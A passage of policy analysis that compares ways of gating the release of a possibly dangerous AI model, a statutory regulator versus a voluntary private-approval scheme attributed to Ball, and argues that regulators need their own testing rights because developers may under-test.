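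With a separate statutory regulator, the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, and the model would stay unreleased while a court heard any appeal. This gives the most protection if the danger is real. If the alarm is false, the delay could last for months, customers would lose a useful product, and a foreign rival might release something just as dangerous. Officials who first saw the model that week could hardly review it properly, so the regulator would need people inside the company from early in the model's training. Refusing a release would also not address theft of the model or the company's own use of it, unless the regulator had authority over those too.

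Under Ball's scheme, a private body could presumably withdraw its approval, and the developer would then lose its protection from lawsuits. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developer could accept that loss and launch anyway.

All these arrangements depend on the developer running the test and reporting the result honestly. A company that knows a bad result will block its launch has an incentive not to test thoroughly, and a stronger regulator increases that incentive. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty, as the scandal over earthquake data at Hamaoka showed. A regulator that can stop a launch therefore also needs the right to run its own tests on the model.
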